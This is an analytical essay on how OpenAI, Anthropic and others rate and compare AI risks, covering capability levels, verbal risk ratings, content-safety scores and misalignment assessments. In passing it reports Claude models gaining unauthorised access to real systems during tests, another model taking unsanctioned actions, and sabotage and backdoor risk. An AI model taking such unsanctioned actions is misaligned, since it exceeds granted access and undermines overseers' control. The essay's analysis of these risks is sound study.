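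The definition of severe harm is the weaker of the two links because it sets only a minimum. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe, and says that a Critical biological capability could lead to millions of deaths. Two capabilities could therefore both meet the definition even if one threatens a thousand times as much harm as the other.

The general definition of High is no more precise, since it contains no figure for a "significant" increase. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and doubles the yearly chance of a cyberattack from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. If either attack would kill 5,000 people, the model adds 5 expected deaths a year through biological attacks and 100 through cyberattacks, yet both increases could fairly count as significant.

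Self-improvement fits the general definition of High poorly. OpenAI describes High in this category as a milestone which suggests that AI research may be starting to accelerate. By that point, the company wants to have made real progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. High is therefore an early warning about a later danger, whereas in biology it means that terrorist attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent.

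Required safeguards are a better candidate for what the levels compare. High may mark the point in every domain at which OpenAI considers release without special safeguards unacceptable. If so, the levels would support at least one comparison across domains. GPT-5.6 had reached High in cybersecurity but not in self-improvement, so without those safeguards its cyber risk would have exceeded OpenAI's tolerance and its self-improvement risk would not. The comparison works only when one risk has reached High and the other hasn't. GPT-5.6 had reached High in both biology and cybersecurity, and the levels can't show which of the two risks exceeded OpenAI's tolerance by more.

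But the requirements at High differ by area. OpenAI asks for security controls in all three areas, plus safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and against misalignment only in cybersecurity. These differences could also grow. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards "in that capability area". It must first assess that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Such a change in biology would lower the requirements for High there without changing those in cybersecurity.

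Critical gives the firmest basis of any level for comparing risks, because each risk that reaches it triggers the same instruction to halt. But the shared instruction shows only that OpenAI considers each danger bad enough to stop for, not which is worse. A building may likewise have the same evacuation rule for a fire and a gas leak, even if one is more dangerous.

A model's level in one domain can matter in practice for another. Mowshowitz doubts, without much confidence, that the GPT-6.2 models deserve Critical in biology, and says he would worry more about it if they weren't already Critical in cybersecurity. This makes sense for protections that cover the whole model, such as encrypting its weights or monitoring its actions, but less so for misuse filters, because blocking requests for exploits doesn't block requests for pathogens.

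The texts support only a loose comparison of capability levels across risk areas. High in biology and High in cybersecurity are probably similar enough to say that OpenAI considers both capabilities too dangerous to release without protection, but the texts don't support saying that the two are equally dangerous. For self-improvement, even the loose comparison is doubtful.

### Astra at the Critical level

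In July 2026 OpenAI ruled out Critical cyber capability in GPT-5.6 Sol after testing the model for days on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws but never turned them into a complete working attack, mainly because it was poor at judging which flaws deserved more effort.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated the model as Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

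The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public version. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

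Outside testing by Irregular, a security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal. Exploits in a browser and an operating system are strong evidence, but someone with a stricter idea of "many" or "hardened" might have left Astra at High. The date of the designation therefore depended partly on how OpenAI read its own wording, though I would not make too much of this, since treating a borderline model as Critical is the cautious choice.

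OpenAI didn't claim in its announcement that cyberattacks had become the greatest danger from its models, and the designation doesn't imply it. OpenAI's models were already approaching High in biology in June 2025, but the company didn't treat a model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. By September cyber had reached Critical, while biology was still at High in November. If the levels were on a common scale, cyber would have overtaken biology as a danger within a few months.

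A more mundane explanation is that cyber capability is easier to demonstrate. Testers can let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory to see whether it gets in, but for biology they have only proxies. One proxy used for GPT-5.6 was predicting which variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly. Sol scored 0.529 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600, and it is hard to know what passing that threshold would have meant for the chance of a pandemic.

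The Critical designation also doesn't show whether the remaining risk went up. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's failure rate was therefore about a fifth of Sol's (8.5% against 41%). If those rates held in real use, which they may not, Astra would be the riskier model only if each of its failures did more than about five times as much harm. That is quite possible for a model that can break into hardened systems.

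### From four levels to two, and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. The company scored risk both before and after safeguards. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium overall because it was borderline medium in persuasion and low in every other category.

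The overall rating had the problem described above because picking the highest of several scores requires a common scale. OpenAI's release rule avoided this problem. It required a model to score medium or below in each category after safeguards, which can be checked without comparing categories.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", saying it hadn't used them in practice, and redefined High and Critical as capability thresholds. This removed some tempting but meaningless comparisons, such as medium persuasion against low cyber. It also removed information, because "below High" now covers both a model nowhere near the threshold and one that just missed it. The GPT-6 Astra system card partly makes up for this by reporting that the model fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which is still below the indicative threshold for High in self-improvement.

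OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra close to that level, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin reported that the company thought the existing document, mostly from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the existing definitions, unchanged.

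OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement framework by early December. The OpenAI *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still has sections for the same three tracked areas and for High and Critical evaluations. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. If the new framework follows that pattern, more protections will apply to a whole model, whatever domain triggered them. The levels would then lead to more of the same protections, though they still wouldn't measure the same amount of harm.

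### Coloured zones

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses colours for a similar purpose. In each domain, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks an intolerable outcome. Models in the green zone are fit for routine deployment with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger protections and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require a halt to development, deployment or both.

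In a companion report from July 2025, the two organisations applied the colours to recent models. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, while most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models. No model crossed a red line in any domain.

People compare colours even more readily than words, because they know from traffic lights that yellow is worse than green. The comparison is sound if it is about the response each risk requires. A model that is yellow for persuasion and green for cyberattacks needs tighter control of its persuasive abilities and only routine monitoring of its hacking. But its persuasion wouldn't necessarily do more damage. The framework's developers set the yellow threshold separately for each domain, and if they set it at a lower level of harm for persuasion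 than for cyberattacks, a model could be yellow in the less harmful domain and green in the more harmful one.

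## What "very low" and "low" risk ratings compare

Capability levels leave out safeguards, so they can't show how much danger remains when a model is in use. Anthropic tries to estimate that danger in its risk reports, using verbal ratings such as "very low". It puts the ratings for sabotage, automated research and two kinds of weapons in one row of a table, so readers will almost inevitably compare them.

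### From thresholds to overall assessments

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy matched each capability level to the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, as GovAI explains. Version 3 of the policy still has thresholds, but the company now uses its risk reports to judge the overall danger.

Anthropic explains the change partly by competition. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough, so it asks for a strong argument for safety instead of a fixed set of measures.

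The measurement problem had already come up. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had not crossed the old threshold for automated AI research. It added that confirming this was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Overall assessments are no less subjective than the threshold judgments they replaced. Assessors have to estimate the size of a risk, which depends on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the quality of the safeguards. But overall assessments address how dangerous a model is, which is what most people want to know.

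### The February ratings

Anthropic rated four threats in its first report under the new policy. "Non-novel" weapons are known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that an individual or small group might make with a model's help. Novel weapons would be new designs that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

| Threat | Anthropic's view of its models | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | No dangerous, coherent goals | Very low but not negligible |
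| Automated research and development | Far from able to automate the work fully | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | High levels of relevant knowledge in the strongest model | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced actors | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

On this scale, automated research ranks lowest, sabotage and non-novel weapons rank equally in the middle, and novel weapons rank highest. But the steps have no definitions, so although "very low but not negligible" presumably ranks above "very low", it could be the same rating with a warning attached. Just below the table, Anthropic also uses "low" for the whole range, writing that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models".

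Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons higher than the risk from non-novel ones, even though it judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help a well-resourced team make novel weapons. The model knew enough about non-novel weapons that the company ran filters to block dangerous requests. Those filters may explain the ratings, since Anthropic listed them as a protection against non-novel weapons but listed only continued monitoring of capabilities for novel ones. The higher rating could also reflect the much larger potential damage from novel weapons, or the difficulty of judging such an uncertain threat, and "low" would mean something different under each explanation.

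### Probability, expected harm and confidence

A risk can be low in one sense and not in another, as three invented risks show.

| Risk | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| C | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

If "low" describes probability, A and B get the same rating, although B's expected harm is a hundred times A's. If it describes expected harm, B and C get the same rating, although C is a hundred times as likely as B. A developer might also know C's figures from long records of similar accidents but be guessing at B's, so a rating that reflected confidence could give B and C different ratings.

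Anthropic's usage has varied. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This rating seems to describe the probability of a type of event.

By August 2026, the company had defined misalignment risk as expected harm. Mowshowitz, who goes through the August report claim by claim, explains that it covers three types of misalignment: known forms, unknown forms that appear across many situations, and unknown forms that appear only in particular contexts. For each type, Anthropic considers the probability *p* that it occurs, the harm *h* to expect if it does, and the fraction *u* of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

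risk = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

Anthropic assesses these factors in words. For instance, it considers severe, widespread and unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and the resulting harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The formula helps readers see what the rating depends on, but it can't produce the rating because these phrases have no numerical values.

The "very low" rating for automated research was closer to a statement about capability, namely that Opus 4.6 was far from able to do the work. Anthropic has since said it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for this threat.

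Anthropic gives some figures for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. For ten actors, the range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. These two figures differ by a factor of 400 and match the lowest and highest estimates that Mowshowitz reports.

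Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low. He expects states would attempt such weapons more often if they thought they could succeed, and he points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps.

These figures also suggest that "low" can't describe the whole threat's expected harm. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of its range for novel weapons is 0.2% a year, and it anticipates at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, so the expected damage at that probability would be at least twice as high. The rating presumably describes the probability, or only the part of the risk that Anthropic's own models add.

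### One company's risk or the whole industry's

Anthropic says its overall assessment of each threat addresses both Anthropic's marginal risk and the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. The February table has one rating per threat, with no label showing which of the two risks it describes.

A developer's marginal risk can be much lower than the industry-wide risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack with AI-assisted weapons would be 1 in 10,000 if every developer were like Anthropic. If Anthropic alone withdrew its models, most attackers would switch to another company's, and the chance would fall only to 0.95 in 10,000. Anthropic's marginal risk would then be 0.05 in 10,000, a twentieth of the industry-wide figure.

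Sabotage risk doesn't shift between companies as easily as weapons risk does. If Anthropic stopped using a model that tampered with its safety research, that tampering would end, and no other company's model would take its place inside Anthropic. Switching from industry-wide to marginal ratings would therefore tend to lower the weapons rating more than the sabotage rating, and could reverse their order.

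### The 50% exchange rate

In a footnote on sabotage, Anthropic compares two threats numerically by counting a 50% rise in the chance of a global catastrophe as about half the catastrophe's expected harm. The catastrophe is the kind Anthropic discusses under automated research, where very fast technical progress upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems with dangerous goals.

This exchange rate simplifies a hard comparison by counting only how much sabotage changes the chance of catastrophe. The 50% is a proportional increase, so the same sabotage does more expected harm when that chance is already higher. It would raise a 2% chance to 3%, an increase of one percentage point, but a 20% chance to 30%, an increase of ten points.

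The exchange rate leaves out the chance that sabotage happens, so it isn't enough to compare the ratings in the table. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an eventual catastrophe, counting all developers and future models, and successful sabotage would raise it to 15%. If the chance of such sabotage by Opus 4.6 is 1 in 10,000, sabotage by the model adds 5 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. The chance that Opus 4.6 itself causes one by automating research might be only 1 in a million, since it is far from capable of doing so. Sabotage would then be the larger risk, as the February ratings seem to imply, even though Anthropic considers its potential impact slightly smaller.

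Anthropic offers no similar conversion between sabotage and an attack with known weapons, so that tie in the table rests on the words alone.

### What changed by August 2026

The rating for misalignment stayed the same after at least one increase in capability, even though the risk rose. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* covered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The overall risk was still "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's system card.

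In the August report, Anthropic raised its risk ratings for misalignment and non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low". It also rated automated research "low", with less confidence than before. Novel weapons had been rated "low" since February. All four threats now had the same rating, so the ratings no longer ranked any of them above another.

Secondary accounts differ on what changed. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes tampering by models as a smaller hazard, although Anthropic puts its potential impact near that of the top risks. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says automated research stayed at "low", but it was "very low" in the February table.

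That last discrepancy may come from a revision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the February report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive private data. METR accepted the August rating, agreeing that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Models can cross this threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic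 said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

Models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that the company's staff had solved, according to Mowshowitz, and the company thinks a full substitute would score about 85%.

A risk can be rated low even after the threshold is crossed, because Anthropic intends the threshold as a warning. Anthropic worries most about a runaway acceleration, in which AI achieves the equivalent of a thousandfold or greater increase in scale within a year. But a reader who saw only the word "low" would not know how close the warning was.

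The misalignment ratings from February and August cover slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic's sabotage category included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. Narrowing a category should lower its risk if nothing else changes, so August's higher rating may understate how much Anthropic's assessment had worsened.

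### How uncertainty raised the misalignment rating

Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low" for misalignment. It chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain.

Anthropic had disclosed three of these incidents two weeks before the report. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That incident had already happened when Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low" in February, in a review that focused on Opus 4.6.

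Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic did not publish its own assessment of those runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), until October.

Uncertainty can raise expected harm even if the most likely estimate stays the same. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its models have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, but sees a 5% chance that its safety arguments are badly wrong and the figure is 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is about 6 in 100,000. If new incidents raise the chance that the arguments are badly wrong to 20%, the average rises to about 21 in 100,000, although the most likely estimate is still 1 in 100,000.

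If Anthropic's misalignment rating describes expected harm, Anthropic was right to raise it, and "very low" was justified only if its arguments were sound. Anthropic may instead have added a safety margin to its estimate. That would also be sensible, but readers couldn't then fairly compare the rating with one that has no margin. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons "low" and noted the uncertainty separately, whereas in August it raised its misalignment rating because of uncertainty.

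The formula gives another reason to doubt "very low", since a total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden backdoor, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total must therefore be at least "low".

This rating also received less outside scrutiny than the one for automated research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check the reasoning, but not much of the evidence behind it.

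### The gap in the biological filters

The rating for non-novel weapons rose because Anthropic had been wrong about its own safeguards. Its biological filters had an eleven-month gap because the contractors' traffic carried an "internal use" flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the gap the most serious thing in the August report. The gap was open when Anthropic wrote its February report, and the company has since revised that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

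A capability level would not have changed, but an assessment that relies on a filter is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of where the filter is running.

A small gap in a filter's coverage can triple the number of dangerous requests that get through. If a filter checks every request and stops 99% of the dangerous ones, 1% get through. If 2% of dangerous requests then bypass the filter, about 3% get through, even though the filter works as well as before on the requests it checks.

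A higher rating makes sense even if this gap did no harm. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic worried mainly about the likelihood of similar gaps, and a failure that went unnoticed for most of a year is good evidence that others could exist.

### When a word is better than a number

Anthropic has described its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk". Its ratings don't do this, but there are good reasons to leave some of them as words. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Anthropic's staff can't agree on a likelihood for the risk from automated research, so if the company put it at 0.003%, readers would think the estimate was more precise than it is. Some would also add that figure to equally uncertain ones for other threats.

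Words are also good enough for some comparisons. Anthropic wrote that misalignment risk was higher than for previous models, and an evaluator can often judge such an order within one threat without knowing the size of either risk. Words cause problems in comparisons between threats and in decisions that depend on amounts. In February, Anthropic concluded from "low" risks that its continued development passes a societal cost-benefit test. But "low" could describe an expected loss of $1 billion a year or $100 billion a year, and benefits that outweigh the first may not outweigh the second.

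Anthropic could keep the words and attach rough probability ranges to them. For example, "very low" might mean that Anthropic would be surprised by a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000. A range that wide wouldn't imply much precision, but it would make disagreements easier to understand. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" for misalignment and notes that the ratings have no strict definitions. Without definitions, it is hard to tell whether he thinks the danger is greater than Anthropic does or just uses the words differently.

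## How everyday harms are measured beside catastrophic ones

Developers report hateful, sexual and self-harm content as test scores, usually the share of a model's replies that follow the company's content rules, rather than giving it a capability level or a risk rating. The scores run to three decimal places, so they look more exact than a rating such as "low", but they measure something much narrower than risk.

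### From a prompt to a score

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a content test called Production Benchmarks. The company starts from real conversations and picks hard ones, in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies. Recent models had scored close to full marks on an older set of prompts. OpenAI sorts the conversations into eight categories, including self-harm, gore, sexual content involving minors, and hate, which now covers harassment. The new model replies to each conversation without the filters that surround it in OpenAI's products, so that the test measures the model's own behavior. A grader decides whether each reply breaks the relevant policy, and the score is the share of replies that don't.

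GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 on hate, so about 2 in 100 replies broke the policy. It scored 0.708 on gore, where about 29 in 100 did. This gap doesn't show that the model handles gore worse in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and the gore prompts may be harder. The scores are more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, but only within one table, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and prompts over time and warns against comparing scores across system cards.

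A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.000, so for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It found that the model had improved at both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise has separate tests for harmful and harmless requests. But Anthropic generally tests the finished model with its safeguards included, so its harmlessness rates aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's content scores.

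OpenAI also tests everyday and catastrophic risks under nearly opposite conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models' August update, the company runs content tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the limit of what the model can do. The content scores therefore reflect performance at normal settings, though not on normal prompts, while the capability results are closer to a worst case.

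### How often failures happen and how bad they are

OpenAI separately estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the violations automatically. The sample was roughly representative, though it excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

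The forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies. Sol's failure rate on the hard hate prompts, 1.8%, is about 200 times higher, though the two categories don't match exactly. The benchmark is therefore a very poor measure of how often violations occur in everyday ChatGPT use. Still, the forecast rate would mean 86,000 harassment violations per billion replies.

The two methods can give opposite results on whether a model has improved. On the hard prompts for sexual content, Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.948 against 0.944. In the simulation, violations of the same policy rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The increase may be noise, because OpenAI compared several categories using a test that would flag about one in ten of them even if nothing had changed. If it is real, the model produces 200,000 more violations per billion replies. OpenAI judged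 that the rate was still low, that the model met its safety bar, and that the result didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

Both the score and the forecast count each violation once, whether it is a crude joke about an ethnic group or a long message written to torment one person. The categories also differ in severity. OpenAI's gore policy covers only graphic or gratuitous gore, while help with actual violence falls under "violent illicit behavior", where Sol scored 0.934. Seven failures in 100 in that category could easily matter more than 29 in 100 on gore. Harm also depends on the reader, since the same reply about self-harm may be harmless to a novelist and dangerous to someone in crisis.

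Estimating expected harm would require knowing how often failures occur, what share of them get past the filters, and how much harm those cause on average. OpenAI's simulation gives a decent estimate only of how often failures occur.

### The layout of system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic have tended to put these results in different places.

| Card (2026) | Content safety starts | Severe-risk assessment starts | Alignment starts |
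|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | Page 5 | Page 32 | Page 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Page 51 | Page 12 | Page 78 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Page 7 | Page 71 | Page 20 |
| GPT-6.2, November | Section 3 | Section 2 | Section 4 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from 7 October, still put content safety near the front, but the GPT-6.2 card, published six weeks later, put the assessment of severe risks ahead of it. Hate speech can't have become much less important in that time. The severe-risk assessment may have moved forward because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level in self-improvement, or someone may have preferred the new layout.

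Page counts are no better as a guide. In the GPT-5.6 card, eight categories of disallowed content share about four pages, while biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement get roughly 11 pages each, even though the model was below High in self-improvement. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic spends about two pages on child safety and 29 on model welfare, the question of whether the model has interests that matter. Anthropic presumably doesn't consider child abuse the smaller problem, but a content result fits in one row of a table however serious the harm.

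Google has used shorter model cards with separate reports on severe risks. Its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave content safety results as changes from the previous model, so readers could tell whether the model had got better or worse, but not how often it failed.

### OpenAI's lists of the most important things to know

OpenAI's numbered lists are a better test of whether order signals priority. The GPT-5.6 list has six items, starting with cyber capability, and none covers everyday content, although the model's gore score had fallen. The GPT-6 Astra list also starts with cyber, and the last of its seven items covers challenging user requests and protections for under-18s. The GPT-6.2 list, as Mowshowitz summarises it, again starts with cyber and omits everyday content.

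The lists probably reflect mainly what had changed since the previous model, although they look like a ranking with cyberattacks at the top and everyday harms at the bottom. OpenAI treated the main model in all three launches as High in biology, yet neither the Astra list nor the GPT-6.2 list has an item on it. Astra's biology level hadn't changed from the previous model's. The sixth item for Astra is partly about making fewer unauthorised purchases, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI thought this mattered more than biological weapons.

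OpenAI also has to present a product in these lists. It puts Astra's better alignment third and the news that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor fifth, though a reader interested in risk might well want the bad news first. Position on these lists is therefore weak evidence of priority, but the repeated absence of everyday content suggests that OpenAI rarely considers it the main safety news about a launch.

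### When content scores fall and the model still comes out

A low content score doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI refers to a safety bar for content but doesn't list a passing score beside the results, and it released all the models described here. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant had scored 0.802 on hate, down from 0.897 for the previous version, so its failure rate on those prompts had nearly doubled. In July 2026, the gore score fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.585 for Luna, the cheapest model in the family.

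The August 2026 update to ChatGPT is the most informative case because OpenAI compared the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the version of GPT-5.5 Instant in use since June and explained the declines. The self-harm figures come from long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
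| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Self-harm, simulated | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI found all three declines from June to August statistically significant. The failure rate on self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and the rate on sexual content nearly tripled. OpenAI said that another layer of protection stops graphic erotica from reaching users, and it cited stricter protections against both gore and sexual content for users it believes are under 18. For self-harm, it said that online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

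These are fairly good answers for gore and sexual content. The tests leave out the filters, so a worse model behind a good filter may do no more harm than before. The baseline matters too, because the August model beat the original GPT-5.5 Instant on all three tests. OpenAI had raised that model's scores through updates after release, and it can do the same for the August model. When harms are frequent and mostly small, releasing a model, counting the failures and fixing them is workable, and a strict gate might block a model that is safer in most other ways.

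I find the argument less convincing for self-harm. One bad reply might contribute to a death, which no update can reverse. Online experiments are closer to real life than simulated conversations, but the worst cases are rare and users may not reveal what happened afterwards. Developers group self-harm with the everyday content scores because they can test it with ordinary prompts, even though a single case can be as serious as a death in a weapons attack.

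### A single grade and a set of dimensions

When hazards are scored separately, readers must decide which scores matter most. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines them (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). It tests chatbots on 12 hazards, including hate, sexual content, defamation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that could kill many people. Automatic evaluators mark whether each reply violates the benchmark's standard, and MLCommons converts the overall share of violations into one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

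Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. One chatbot gives 60 bad replies about sexual content, another gives 60 about weapons, and neither fails anywhere else. Both fail on 60 of 12,000 prompts, or 0.5%, so they get the same overall grade. The calculation treats a bad reply about weapons as equal to one about sexual content. The number of prompts also acts as a weight, so adding prompts about defamation would make defamation count for more, even if it caused no more real-world damage.

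MLCommons probably didn't intend the equal counting as a judgment of how bad the hazards are. It also publishes a grade for each hazard, which would distinguish the two chatbots. But anyone who buys a system based on its overall grade accepts the equal counting, knowingly or not. The grade "Good" is also relative. It means the system has roughly as many violations as a reference system built from existing models, so it doesn't show that the remaining harm is acceptable.

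Anthropic's *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025) covers subjects ranging from biological threats to fraud and child safety. It sets out five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. For each, Anthropic considers factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, how much the technology contributes, and whether the company can do anything about it.

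The company doesn't weight the dimensions or compute a total. If one harm is worse than another on every dimension, the order is clear. Otherwise someone has to use judgment, for example when comparing a fraud that takes its victims' savings with a harassment campaign that costs one person far less money but leaves lasting fear. Unlike AILuminate, this approach doesn't falsely treat bad replies as equal. But two careful people could use it to rank the same harms differently, and an outsider couldn't show that either had made a mistake. A smaller problem is that the dimensions overlap, so a fraud that causes distress appears under two of them and may seem worse for that reason alone.

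### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms

Critics have long suspected that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms already happening. An opinion article on the Indian news site The Wire argues that companies have a motive for this, since warning about a hypothetical threat costs far less than fixing the damage their products already do. The article also calls the catastrophic risk low, with no obvious path from current models to ones that evade human control. Models have since broken into real systems during tests, which makes that assessment less convincing. The point about motive doesn't depend on it, because a company can neglect one real danger while talking about another.

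The usual reply to the claim that catastrophic risks distract from everyday harms is that worrying about one needn't reduce worry about the other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that people should generally assume such claims are false. Someone who comes to distrust AI companies because of weapons risks may well become more willing to regulate them to address bias.

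Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They then measured how much participants worried about different risks. If the claim is right, people who read the catastrophic headlines should have worried less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

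The headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without lowering concern about immediate ones. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms overall, so that concern had plenty of room to fall, which makes the lack of a drop more convincing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about nearby harms such as job disruption and damage to relationships or mental health.

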